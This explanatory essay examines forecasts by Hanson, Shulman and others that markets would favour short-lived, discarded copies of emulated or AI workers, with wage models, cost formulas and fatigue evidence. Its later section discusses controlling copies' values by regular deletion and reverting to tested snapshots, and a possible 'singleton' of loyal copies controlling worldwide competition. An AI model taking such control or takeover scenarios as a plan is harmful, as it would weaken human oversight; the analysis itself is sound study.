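# Economic incentives to create and discard copies of digital workers

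## Copyable workers and the wages they would earn

A digital worker is a mind or program that does a person's job and can be copied. It might be an emulation, which is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job, or another kind of artificial intelligence. If an employer can copy such a worker like a file, it can start a fresh copy for one task and end it when the task is done. Robin Hanson (an economist at George Mason University), Carl Shulman and others have forecast that competitive markets would favour this practice, and that most digital workers would exist for a few hours. They base this forecast on the claim that copying would push a digital worker's wage down to little more than the price of the hardware it runs on.

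Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the magazine *Extropy*, argued that cheap copying would make the population of emulated minds, which he called uploads, grow rapidly and their wages fall. He later wrote a formal growth model, which is undated but has references up to 1998. Shulman (2010) introduced the superorganism, a group of related copies who will each accept deletion to further the group's aims. Hanson (2016) developed the scenario at book length in *The Age of Em*, where he calls an emulation an "em", and published a revised and expanded edition in 2018.

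### What an emulation is, and how far off

Hanson's 1994 method for emulating a person's brain on a computer requires little understanding of the mind. Researchers would first learn how small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, behave. They would then take one brain apart, record every unit along with its state and connections, and simulate all the units together. If the model of each unit is good enough, the simulation should respond as the original person would. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new type of machine without knowing how the program works.

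A program could also imitate a person's behavior without reproducing the internal processes that cause it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls this a simulation and gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would pick up the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. Employers would care about this difference because most jobs involve situations that no record covers.

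Nobody has emulated a human brain, or a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. The main obstacle is data. No method yet records more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, spike by spike, and the team expects physical limits to prevent this in mammals for the foreseeable future. Mapping the wiring has gone better. The cost per reconstructed neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even so, the largest piece of human brain anyone has mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

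In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the HHMI Janelia institute and others. It is the largest brain map to date. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of the fly's wiring "playing" computer games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each cell. Lifelike movement is also weak evidence of a successful upload. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes how Tuthill and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained a network to translate between the two. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though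 the combination is biologically meaningless. This is a reason to be cautious about companies' claims, such as the one in The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. When that article was published, the start-up, Eon Systems, had not released the part of its work that joined brain to body.

Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, is nonetheless fairly hopeful. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he argues that recent methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, whereas a 2023 estimate put the cost of the checking alone at $7 billion or more. He expects a human brain running on a computer in the next few decades rather than the next few years.

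### What a copy costs

A human emulation's state would be data, so its owner could save it at any moment. A snapshot is a saved state from which any number of copies can start. Each copy begins with the same memories and habits, then develops separately. Copies can also run at different speeds. Hanson's "kilo-em" runs a thousand times faster than a human, so it would finish an eight-hour working day in 29 seconds.

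Later arguments depend on distinguishing several costs. Making a copy means writing a snapshot into blank hardware, which takes little more than a data transfer. Scanning the original brain may be very expensive, but it happens only once.

The running cost is the price of hardware, energy and cooling for one hour of the mind's own experience. Hanson expects emulations to spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling. He also expects total cost to rise in proportion to speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, so an hour of experience would cost roughly the same at any speed in that range.

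A fresh copy must also learn what its task requires, and the cost of running it while it learns is the briefing cost. This excludes general training, because an employer can train one mind, take the snapshot afterwards and spread the expense over every copy. Briefing covers only what is specific to the job, such as the client, the contract and what happened the day before. Half an hour of briefing raises the cost of a one-hour task by half and the cost of an eight-hour task by a sixteenth.

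The cost of storage is harder to judge. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, a snapshot of a human brain, with its roughly 86 billion neurons, would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, ten to twenty times the size that Hanson assumed in 1994. (The raw images from scanning a human brain would be far larger, at 2 zettabytes or more, but they aren't needed to run a copy.) Hanson thinks that emulations could afford to save themselves at least once every five minutes of experience. At a petabyte per snapshot, this would require very cheap storage or a way to save only what has changed. Snapshots would also have to be protected from theft. In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagined a stolen copy being multiplied into millions of hidden slaves.

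### Ending, archiving and slow retirement

"Disposable" is a loose word for what happens to a copy after its task. Its owner may end it by stopping it and erasing its state. The owner may instead archive it by stopping it and storing its state, so that someone could restart it intact even a century later. In slow retirement, the copy keeps running at a small fraction of normal speed and at a proportionally lower cost. Someone who objects to erasing minds may not object to archiving them. Hanson's descriptions of these outcomes vary. At one point in *The Age of Em*, he describes most emulations as temporary copies that are deleted after a short task. Elsewhere in the book, and in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he describes short-lived copies as either ending or retiring.

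Hanson calls slow retirement very cheap, and it is for a worker with a long career behind it. For a copy that has worked only one eight-hour day, the relative cost depends on the speed at which it retires. A year at human speed contains 8,766 hours of experience, so it would cost about 1,100 times as much as the copy's working day. At a thousandth of human speed, the copy would experience about nine hours in a year, which would cost roughly as much as one more working day. At a millionth, the cost would be negligible, but the copy would experience only about half a minute of retirement per year. Hanson adds that a slow retiree can expect to last only as long as the civilisation around it stays stable.

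### Why wages would fall towards running cost

Hanson's example in 1994 was a contract lawyer who has become an upload. An hour of her work sells for $100, and running her for an hour costs $2 (the figures here are invented). She does not mind whether there are more of her. A lender offers to pay for a copy's hardware, and she agrees because the copy, though it would start with no possessions and a debt, could bill $100 an hour, pay for its hardware, repay the loan and still think its life worth living. Another lender can make the same offer the next day, to her or to the copy.

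Each new copy gets clients by charging less. The loan that finances a copy is still a good investment when lawyers earn $50 an hour, or even $10. The lawyers also need machines, and until factories catch up with demand, machine owners can raise the rent for an hour of running time from $2 to perhaps $3. Wages keep falling and rents keep rising until the gap between them no longer repays the person who finances the next copy. A wage that covers a digital worker's running cost and little more is a subsistence wage.

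Human labour markets have mostly avoided this in the last few centuries because children are slow to raise and train, and economies have grown faster than populations. But a copied lawyer can start work at once, so the supply of lawyers can grow as fast as factories make hardware. Even if only a few capable uploads accept copying at low pay, the wage drops to the lowest that any one of them will take, and many of the lawyers still working will be copies of that one.

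Hanson named several things that could keep wages from falling all the way to subsistence. The few willing uploads might conspire to hold wages up. All the copies of one person might decide together how many more to make, much as a software firm sets its price above the cost of one more disc. People's values could also set a floor, if no capable upload thought a copy worth making at the going wage. Hanson doubted that this floor would last because minds that accept low pay would multiply, but that claim about selection needs its own argument. Otherwise, wages fall to bare subsistence, the point at which any further cut in a worker's living standard would reduce output by more than it saved.

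Hanson put the same reasoning into algebra in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output Y depends on labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K, with A for the general level of technology:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Labour is the sum of human labour H and machine labour U, where U counts only machines intelligent enough to replace a person. Investors can buy computers at a price P and use them either as ordinary computers or as intelligent machines. They will shift money towards whichever use earns more until both earn the same. Once intelligent machines are worth building at all, this ties the wage to the rent on a computer:

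wage = (I + d) · P

Here I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The wage includes both because a computer's owner must recover the interest on its price and its loss of value. Suppose a machine that can run one worker costs $10,000, interest is 50 per cent a year (high, but this economy grows very fast), and computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35 per cent. The wage is then about 85 per cent of $10,000, or $8,500 a year, and two years later it is half that. Humans who do the same work earn the same wage, which can fall below what they need to survive.

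Growth speeds up at the same time. While people do all the work that needs intelligence, the model's growth rate is (a + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ), where a is the yearly improvement in general technology and n is the growth of the human population. Hanson's cautious values are α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, a = 1 per cent and n = 1.5 per cent, which give 4.3 per cent a year. When machines supply the labour, labour's share α moves to computers and the rate becomes (a + (α + γ)d) / (1 − β − α − γ), or 45 per cent a year, so output doubles every 18 months.

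In this simplified model, new machines appear instantly and never wear out, and computer prices fall on a fixed schedule whatever happens in the economy. Hardware rents therefore never rise as copies multiply, though they did in the lawyer's case, and only wages adjust. Hanson also found that human wages grow with the economy if customers insist on human service for some jobs and those jobs keep a constant share of output. While computers do only a small part of all jobs, they make the remaining human work more valuable, so wages could rise for a long time before they fell.

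Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *We Won't be Missed*, which models an economy where computing power can do all economically valuable work. Wages in the model converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, meaning what that computing would earn in its best other use. Wages could be comfortable if that other use is very profitable. Labour's share of income shrinks to zero in Restrepo's model, while the share going to wages rises in Hanson's *The Age of Em*. This difference seems to come from how they define labour income, since Hanson counts what emulations earn as wages and Restrepo counts computing power separately from labour.

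### What Hanson assumes, and how low wages go

*The Age of Em* assumes cheap brain emulations, competitive markets and light regulation. It also assumes that people can copy minds but can make only a limited set of useful tweaks to them, because Hanson thinks brains are too complex and too poorly understood for engineers to do more.

In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson and James Hughes, a bioethicist, disagreed about light regulation. Hughes thought the scenario was possible and found it frightening. Hanson had argued that humans could grow richer from their investments while their wages collapsed. Hughes replied that most people have little confidence in that, and he wanted redistribution, a basic income and strong rules to slow the change. Hanson answered that upload wages can stay far above the cost of creating uploads only if somebody prevents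 most uploads from existing. That seems correct, but it also means the forecast could fail, because a government able to ration copies could keep wages up. Hanson accepts this in *The Age of Em*, but doubts that states could coordinate the worldwide surveillance it would take.

His assumption that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive also looks doubtful now. In 2026 companies already sell language-model agents for programming and office work, while Schons estimates that human emulation is still decades away. The wage argument still holds if other AI arrives first, because it requires only workers that are copyable, cheap to run and good substitutes for one another. For a program that isn't paid, "wage" means the price its owner can charge for an hour of its work.

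Under Hanson's assumptions, once emulations of about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful mind tweaks are available, almost all wages lie within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. That many humans would supply enough rivals that no one family of copies could hold out for more. Hanson made a stronger claim to the MIT interviewer, saying that wages would barely cover the cost for an em to exist. The factor of four is looser than that, since at the top of the range, running the worker during its working hours takes only a quarter of its wage.

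Some of the wage pays for hours when the worker is not working. Hanson guesses that emulations might work 12 hours of each day they experience. The hardware also runs for the other 12, while they sleep, eat and relax, so such a worker must earn twice its hourly running cost for each hour it works to break even. An employer could avoid most of the extra cost by using a copy that stops before it needs to sleep.

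## The case that most work would go to short-lived copies

Hanson uses "spur" for a copy that stops before it needs to sleep. In *The Age of Em*, a worker makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur ends or retires by the end of that day. Hanson forecasts that spurs would do most of the work that emulations do, and that many of their tasks would take about an hour of experience. He thinks using spurs would cut costs by "a factor of two or three" but lose whatever a worker might have learned from the task.

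### How much of the work

Short-lived copies could easily outnumber other workers while doing little of the work. Suppose a kept worker, one that goes on running between tasks, works 12 hours a day for 100 years and makes one copy a day that runs for an hour. Over that career the copies outnumber it by about 36,500 to one but do only a thirteenth of the work. Hanson's statement that most emulations are temporary copies could therefore be true even if kept workers did nearly all the work.

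Hanson's claim that spurs do most of the work is stronger. It would require each kept worker in the example to make more than 12 one-hour copies a day. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, he goes further, claiming that most of the emulations existing at any one time would be spurs. If all emulations run at the same speed, that would require more than 24 one-hour copies a day, because the kept worker's hardware also runs while the worker sleeps. Employers would have to prefer short-lived copies for ordinary jobs as well as occasional errands.

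The forecast covers only the jobs that emulations do. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that his scenario only needs emulations to be best at a substantial fraction of job tasks, while other kinds of automation do the rest. Whether other digital workers would also be short-lived depends on whether they have anything like a human need for rest.

Emulations would need sleep because they copy people. Econlib (2016) observed that many of the book's arguments take this form, going from what humans typically do in a situation to what their copies would do. Such an argument can be weak when the situation is very unlike any humans have faced, but it is fairly safe for sleep, since an accurate emulation would probably get tired too.

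### Where the saving comes from

Hanson's chapter summary gives the saving without a calculation. The following is a reconstruction, and it uses only upkeep time, which is the running time a worker spends on sleep, breaks and leisure. Let w be the hours a worker works and u the hours of upkeep that go with them. A kept worker has to run for w + u hours to supply w hours of work. In multiples of the running cost, each working hour therefore costs:

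kept worker = (w + u) / w

A short-lived copy also needs to start rested, so somebody must pay for a period of rest before taking the snapshot. But the rest happens once, and every copy that starts from the snapshot benefits. If n copies share it and each works w hours, the cost of a working hour is:

short-lived copy = 1 + u / (n · w)

With Hanson's 12-hour working day, a kept worker needs 24/12, or 2, hours of running time for each hour of work. If ten copies each work 12 hours from one rested snapshot, they share its 12 hours of rest, so each hour of work needs 1 + 12/120, or 1.1, hours of running time. The contract lawyer whose running cost was $2 an hour would cost her employer $4 per working hour as a kept worker and $2.20 as a series of copies. The kept worker would cost about 1.8 times as much, and this ratio approaches 2 as more copies share the rest.

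If the kept worker has weekends off, the figure rises to 2.8, because five 12-hour days make 60 working hours in a week of 168. Hanson writes in the *Introduction* that emulations would work for "half or more of their waking hours". A worker who sleeps for eight hours a day and works for half of the other sixteen brings the figure to 3, the top of his range. Ordinary human patterns of rest are therefore enough to produce "two or three", as long as many copies share each snapshot.

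The number of copies needed depends on how long each one works. The table shows the cost of a working hour when preparing the snapshot takes 12 hours of rest. The cost for a kept worker is 2.

| Copies sharing one snapshot | Each copy works 12 hours | Each copy works 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 1.012 |

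Day-long copies save the employer money once two of them share a snapshot. One-hour copies each do less work to offset the time the original spent resting, so they are cheaper than a kept worker only when at least 13 share a snapshot. The employer can avoid this threshold by having the original work too. If a kept worker does its own 12 hours and also splits off ten one-hour copies, the employer gets 22 hours of work for 34 hours of running time, or about 1.55 hours of running time per hour of work. The original has to rest for its own work anyway, so each copy adds only the hour it runs.

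If a copy works well only when it remembers a whole weekend off, the worker must rest for 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning, before the snapshot is taken. Ten day-long copies would then need 1.5 hours of running time per working hour, and a hundred would need 1.05.

Running the worker faster during its time off would not make that time any cheaper. In his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander describes an employer who speeds a worker up a thousandfold for a week's holiday, so it returns to work after about ten minutes. The employer waits less but pays just as much, because the worker still experiences a whole week.

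### One night's sleep, used many times

Alexander also invents a surgeon who performs five operations a day and carries nothing over from one day to the next. The employer lets the surgeon sleep for one full night and takes a snapshot in the morning. A copy operates until it begins to tire, then finishes its current operation. The employer deletes it and starts another from the same snapshot. Alexander says his examples are not word for word from the book, but are based on Hanson's more abstract descriptions.

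If the surgeon's copies work 12-hour shifts around the clock, one night's sleep serves 730 of them in a year, and upkeep adds about 0.14 per cent to the cost. The copies never need to exist at the same time, so even an employer with only one operating theatre can make this saving. But the snapshot gets older every day, and an employer can reuse it only while its memories are recent enough for the job. By December, a new copy remembers nothing since January, not even the first operation on a patient who has come back for a second.

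In Alexander's other example, a "trunk" emulation is on holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, but 99.9 per cent of the emulations on the payroll are working at any moment. The formula gives the same result, since 24 hours of leisure spread over a thousand 24-hour shifts adds a thousandth to the cost. Even a two-week holiday would add less than 3 per cent to the cost of a thousand copies that each worked for 12 hours.

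This fits Hanson's forecast in the *Introduction* that most emulations will work hard most of the time and end or retire soon, yet remember a good deal of recent leisure. An employer who wants cheerful, well-rested workers can afford to give one worker plenty of leisure before copying it, but could not afford to give the same leisure to a thousand workers it kept on. Each copy remembers the leisure but has worked the whole time since it was started.

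The saving matters more in Hanson's economy than today because wages there are close to running cost. A firm that pays $4 for an hour of legal work cannot compete for long with one that pays $2.20, unless its lawyers are worth nearly twice as much per hour. In some jobs, a kept worker's memory of clients and past cases might be worth the difference. The gap Hanson allows between wages and hardware cost leaves some room for such workers, but competition would push routine jobs towards short-lived copies.

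### Fatigue and the one-hour task

A copy might stop at the end of the day because it needs sleep, but Hanson expects many to stop after an hour because of mental fatigue. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson estimates that performance falls by about 0.1 per cent per minute of work and recovers by about 1 per cent per minute of rest. An hour of work then lowers performance by 6 per cent, and six minutes of rest restore it. Hanson infers that people need breaks for about a tenth of the working day, with not much more than an hour or two between them. He concludes that employers would design many tasks to take about an hour and that many spurs would last that long.

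These two rates determine what share of the day a worker needs for rest. If both are steady, that share is the same whether breaks come every half hour or every three hours. Working longer without a break only lets performance fall further, to 12 per cent below its starting level after two hours and 18 per cent after three. The right time between breaks therefore depends on how much decline is acceptable in the job, which might be 12 per cent for a proofreader but would have to be lower for an air traffic controller.

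On these figures, the case for one-hour copies is also much weaker than the case for day-long ones. Ending a copy after an hour saves its employer a six-minute break, or about a tenth of the cost of the hour, and six minutes of briefing for the next copy would cancel that saving. Ending a copy at the close of a 12-hour day saves 12 hours of upkeep, which could cover a long briefing. Fatigue is a good reason for hourly breaks but only a slight reason to replace the copy every hour. One-hour spurs make more sense when the job takes an hour and nobody needs that worker afterwards.

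The evidence for the rates is thin. Hanson cites two works. One, a chapter on breaks by Trougakos and Hideg (2009) in *Momentary work recovery*, distinguishes two ways of spending a break, respites and chores, and discusses how breaks affect a person's emotional resources and capacity for self-regulation. It also considers how the job, the individual and the person's motivation might change the effect. The abstract gives no rate per minute, and if those factors matter much, no single rate would fit every worker. The other work, by Alvanchi and colleagues (2012), is about working hours in construction, which is a doubtful guide to the fatigue of an emulated lawyer.

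Later research supports the general idea that breaks help. In *Comparing Relaxation Versus Mastery Microbreak Activity* (2021), 199 people did a monotonous task. Those who had a 40-second break in the middle, either to relax or to do a small activity that gave a sense of mastery, performed better than those who had none. At Hanson's rate, 40 seconds would restore only two-thirds of one per cent, which would be hard to detect in groups of 60 or 70. Recovery may therefore be fastest at the start of a break, in which case a kept worker could manage with less rest than Hanson allows.

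Field evidence on breaks depends heavily on the method. *The impact of within-day work breaks on daily recovery processes* studied Chinese white-collar employees and found that breaks were associated with less fatigue and better mood when employees were measured both before and after each break. It found no significant effect when the measurement before the break was left out, and mixed results when it compared intervals of the day. These findings concern how tired people feel, whereas employers pay for output.

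The loss of 0.1 per cent a minute can't hold indefinitely either. If it did, performance would reach zero after 1,000 minutes, or 16 hours and 40 minutes, and Alexander's holidaymakers would get nothing done for the last third of their 24-hour shift. They would need breaks, and probably sleep. Hanson's figures are reasonable rough guesses about a morning's work, but his case for end-of-day copies doesn't depend on them.

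### Copies that keep secrets

An employer might also want a copy to end because of what it has seen. A human auditor who inspects a company's books goes home remembering its prices, customers and plans. If the auditor is an emulation, it can send in a spur, a copy of itself that reads everything, reports whether the accounts are sound and then ends. Hanson expects spurs to protect privacy this way in auditing and counselling. He also imagines police spurs that study private information and report only the legal violations they find.

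Hanson takes the idea further with a device he calls a safe. Suppose an inventor wants to sell a secret manufacturing process. The buyer will not pay without seeing it, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Each of them puts a spur into a sealed computer. The inventor's spur explains the process to the buyer's spur, which decides whether it is worth the price. The computer releases only a yes or no, and both spurs end. The buyer learns only whether a copy of the buyer who had heard the details would pay. If the answer is yes, the inventor has shown, in Hanson's phrase, that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know".

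The method requires both sides to trust the hardware, and the buyer's spur can judge only what is in the safe with it, so forged test results might fool it. Repeated use also leaks information, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility in a million. The main danger in police work is that people might tolerate searches more readily if nobody remembers them, and a police force with cheap copies could then search everyone all the time. Hanson describes the monitoring as intrusive but thinks it would still protect privacy.

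An employer can avoid paying for a night's sleep by stopping a copy and storing its state, but secrecy gives the employer a reason to erase it. An archived auditor still holds the company's secrets, and anyone who steals the archive can restart the auditor and question it. A spur in slow retirement would be riskier still unless it had no contact with anyone. The secrecy argument would also apply to a digital worker that never slept. It doesn't establish how much of the economy needs such discretion, and secrecy alone would give spurs most of the work only if a great deal of the economy did.

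### Peaks in demand and divided projects

Cheap copying would also let employers meet sudden peaks in demand. An insurer might need 50 claims handlers on a normal day and 5,000 for two days after a storm. It could start 4,950 copies of a trained handler, pay for two days of running time and stop them when the claims are settled. An insurer with human staff would have to make its customers wait. Hardware could still be a bottleneck, since other insurers in the region would be trying to rent machines on the same two days.

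This is a strong reason to start copies quickly but a weaker reason to discard them. The insurer could archive all 4,950 and restart them after the next storm with their memories of the last one. Whether it did would depend on the price of storage and how useful those memories were.

Employers could also meet a deadline by running their existing workers faster. In the *Introduction*, Hanson expects firms to finish large projects on time more often by speeding up the emulations in whichever part is lagging. Running one worker at ten times normal speed for an hour costs the same as running ten copies at normal speed, but the fast worker experiences ten hours and gets tired, while each copy experiences only one. Copies are better for work that divides into separate pieces, such as insurance claims, and a single fast worker is better when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof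 or tangled software.

Copying a worker in the middle of a project can also remove most of the need for briefing. Hanson describes an emulation who plans and trains for a job, then splits into many copies who carry out the plan. Each copy remembers drawing up the plan, so nobody has to explain it. This is probably the most favourable case for short-lived copies, because they start out as rested and prepared as the original. Returning the results is harder, because they go to one worker who remembers the plan but none of its execution, so someone has to read the copies' reports.

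Hanson adds that spurs would interact more with one another than other emulations do. He also expects employers of mass labour to create whole teams together and end or retire them together. A team copied as a unit starts the day with its working relationships already formed. Its members also avoid the disadvantage of dealing with a colleague who was kept on and remembers yesterday's meeting when they do not.

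### How confident Hanson is

Hanson does not present any of this as certain. Alexander quotes him as expecting his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent without that condition. These figures apply to the book as a whole, not specifically to the forecast that spurs will do most of the work, and a partly wrong forecast could still be "usefully informed". If the analysis were worthless whenever the assumptions failed, the ratio of the two figures would suggest that he gave the assumptions about one chance in three, though this is a rough estimate because both figures are minimums. In the *Introduction* he calls his conclusions "educated and often weak guesses" and expects the actual future to be stranger than his scenario.

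The lower figure depends partly on emulations arriving before other AI can do the jobs they would fill. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson defended that order by citing an informal survey in which he asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in the last 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. The median answer was 5 to 10 per cent, which implies two to four centuries for the whole distance. The host, Jim Rutt, guessed 20 to 80 years and argued that emulations would have little point if other AI came first. Given the AI agents now on sale, Rutt's range looks much more plausible, and Hanson's 10 per cent looks less cautious than it did in 2016.

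Alexander admired the book and thought its arguments made sense, but he doubted its level of detail and found it strange that anyone would spend two pages on the swear words of the far future. Hanson had defended detailed forecasting by pointing to past successes. In *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, 80 per cent of the predictions about computing and communication were right, as were 50 per cent of those about other technology. Hanson also cited a set of a thousand published technology forecasts that did significantly better than chance even 10 to 25 years ahead. Alexander replied that these forecasts covered only the next 10 to 30 years and mostly predicted simple quantities. The one comparable project was a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins, and Alexander judged only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct.

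Hanson answers doubts of this kind by saying that people can use the theories of social science to study the future. He supposes that a disruptive technology has arrived and asks how it would change the rest of the world, which he distinguishes from projecting current trends or guessing when a new device will appear. The upkeep calculation is a fair example of what this method can achieve. It assumes only that minds can be copied, that they need rest and that hardware costs money, so it doesn't require a trend or a date for the first emulation.

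Alexander's warning about efficiency is harder for Hanson to answer. Hanson often assumes that a more competitive future will move towards the most efficient institutions. Alexander calls this dangerous and compares it to Watkins's prediction that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. The comparison weakens the forecast about spurs less than some of Hanson's others. Spelling reform fails because everyone has to change together, whereas a single firm could start using day-long copies and undercut its rivals the same week. But the size of its advantage would depend on how many jobs can begin each morning from an old snapshot, and nobody can count those jobs in an economy that does not yet exist.

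## The case that markets would select minds that accept being discarded

A short-lived copy of a lawyer starts the morning with her memories of her home, her friends and her plans for the summer. By evening it has to stop so that another copy can use the hardware. Most people would refuse to work on these terms. If nearly every worker refused, employers would have to keep workers on and pay for their nights and weekends, even if starting new copies from a rested snapshot might have saved money.

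Hanson conceded in 1994 that few productive people would be willing to work for bare subsistence. But as in his argument about wages, an employer needs only one capable person who agrees, because it can copy that person without limit. If no willing person knows the trade, a willing person from another trade can learn it, as long as the expected wage covers the cost of training. Hanson expected investors to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since their copies would be most likely to repay a loan.

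These people would also have to be competent, though perhaps not excellent. Suppose one lawyer in 10,000 would accept being discarded, in a country with 500,000 lawyers (the figures are invented). That gives 50 willing lawyers. If willingness is unrelated to talent, the chance that any of them is among the country's best 1,000 is only about one in ten. But in the earlier example, an hour of work cost $2.20 from day-long copies and $4 from a kept worker, so copies of a willing lawyer who did 45 per cent less work per hour would still match the kept worker's price for the same work. A client would probably choose the cheaper lawyer for a routine lease, but might not for a lawsuit that could ruin them.

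### What a willing lineage could do

A lineage is all the copies that descend from one template. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that a lineage whose members all accept deletion could produce far more than one whose members want to go on living.

The simplest gain comes from choosing the right moment to copy. The employer saves the worker's state at regular intervals and finds the one in which it worked best. When a short task comes in, the employer starts a copy from that state, deletes it afterwards and uses the hardware for another fresh copy. If a job would outlast the worker's peak because it requires studying the material first, the employer takes a new snapshot after the studying and starts copies from it to do the work in short pieces. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an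 hour.

The gain from discarding copies depends on how far a worker's average hour falls below her best. Suppose a lawyer averages 70 per cent of her best hourly output over a 12-hour day. Copies started at her best and stopped after an hour would do about 1.4 times as much per hour. They would also avoid most of the upkeep that doubles the cost of her working hours, so the combined gain would be nearly threefold. Hanson's fatigue figures imply a much smaller gap, of about 6 per cent after an hour. Shulman reasonably includes distraction and boredom as well as tiredness, but two of the studies he cites are about long hospital shifts and rest breaks in computer work. These are better evidence of how tired people perform than of how far an ordinary rested hour falls below the best.

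A good hour might also be partly luck. A lawyer who drafts a contract unusually fast may have been given an easy one, and copying her state from that morning wouldn't make the next contract easier. The employer could check by starting 50 copies from each of several snapshots, giving them all the same contract and comparing the average drafting times.

Shulman expected a larger gain from experiments on training. An employer could teach thousands or millions of copies of one worker by different methods and test them. It could then use the best to build the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so the experiments would be affordable only if the employer could delete the failures and reuse their hardware.

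Peak-state copying raises output once, whereas gains from training can accumulate. Suppose skill among 1,000 trained copies has a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The best copy will typically be about 6.5 per cent better than the average. If each round's winner becomes the next template and the gains carry over, ten rounds make the worker nearly 90 per cent more productive, with 9,990 copies deleted. This assumes that the test measures real skill and that improvement doesn't get harder, and both assumptions favour the argument. Shulman also noted that some discoveries would work only on the mind that produced them. The more common such discoveries were, the harder it would be for other lineages to catch up by borrowing methods.

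Short lives would also keep a worker's loyalties stable. Every copy starts with its snapshot's motives, which an employer can study at length through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. But people change with experience, and a copy that has worked alone for ten years may no longer want what the tested version wanted. In Shulman's scheme, the members of a superorganism agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values can drift, and fresh copies of the tested snapshot replace them.

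Shulman applied this to government as well as business. A ruler could staff an army, a civil service and a police force with copies of one trusted mind and replace each copy after a short period of work. There could be one such officer for every other resident, enforcing a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Two countries that distrust each other could also send joint teams of inspectors from both sides' lineages to look for banned weapons. The inspectors would send only short public messages and regularly return to an earlier saved version, so neither country would have to fear that they would leak its secrets. Shulman therefore thought superorganisms would make it easier to form a "singleton", a single body able to control competition worldwide. He considered this dangerous if its values were bad and useful if it prevented a ruinous race between emulations.

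### Why a small advantage could be enough

When wages are at subsistence, a modestly more productive lineage can outbid others for hardware. Suppose a machine rents for $2 an hour and an ordinary lineage earns exactly $2 an hour on it, while a more productive lineage earns $2.20. The more productive lineage can offer $2.10 and still make a profit, but the ordinary lineage can't pay more than $2, so it loses the machine. The same 10 per cent advantage would hardly matter if lawyers still earned $100 an hour, because a lawyer earning that much could easily pay more than $2.10 for the machine. Shulman concluded that superorganisms could become most of the emulation population in an unregulated market.

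The following calculation shows how fast that could happen. A lineage's odds are its number of working copies divided by everyone else's. If the odds are multiplied by g every time the lineages reinvest their earnings in new copies, then after t rounds:

odds after t rounds = starting odds · g^t

In the example, the lineage that earns $2.20 can pay for 1.1 times as many copies per worker as its rival, whatever the rent. The ratio of its copies to its rival's therefore grows by 10 per cent a round. A lineage with 1 per cent of the market starts with a ratio of 1 to 99, which must grow 99-fold for it to reach half of the market. This takes about 48 rounds at 10 per cent a round, or about 7 if the ratio doubles every round.

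| Growth in odds per round | Rounds from 1 per cent to half the market | Rounds from one in a million to half the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 462 | 1,388 |
| 10 per cent | 48 | 145 |
| 100 per cent (doubling) | 7 | 20 |

A lineage whose starting share is 10,000 times smaller needs only about three times as many rounds, so a handful of willing people could be enough.

How long this takes depends on how quickly the lineages can earn money and use it to run more copies. Hanson's book assumes that the emulation economy doubles every month. If a round also takes a month, 48 rounds take four years. The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed the book for Econlib, considered monthly doubling its craziest claim, because planning rules and shortages of materials would slow growth. If a round takes a year, the same change would take 48 years. That is still much faster than selection among humans,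 since 48 human generations last more than a thousand years.

Hanson gave the Hutterites, an American religious group, as a human example. They averaged nine children per family for a century. If everyone else had two children per family, the ratio of Hutterites to everyone else would grow 4.5 times each generation, and they could go from one in a million people to half the population in about nine generations. But that would require nearly all the children to stay in the group and want large families of their own. Human parents can't guarantee this, but a copied worker starts with exactly its template's attitudes.

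Even among copies, acceptance of being discarded might not be passed on. Short-lived copies leave no descendants, so each new batch inherits its attitudes from the kept template. If the template keeps running between batches, it might change its mind. The employer can prevent this by going back to an old snapshot, but the worker then loses any skills gained since.

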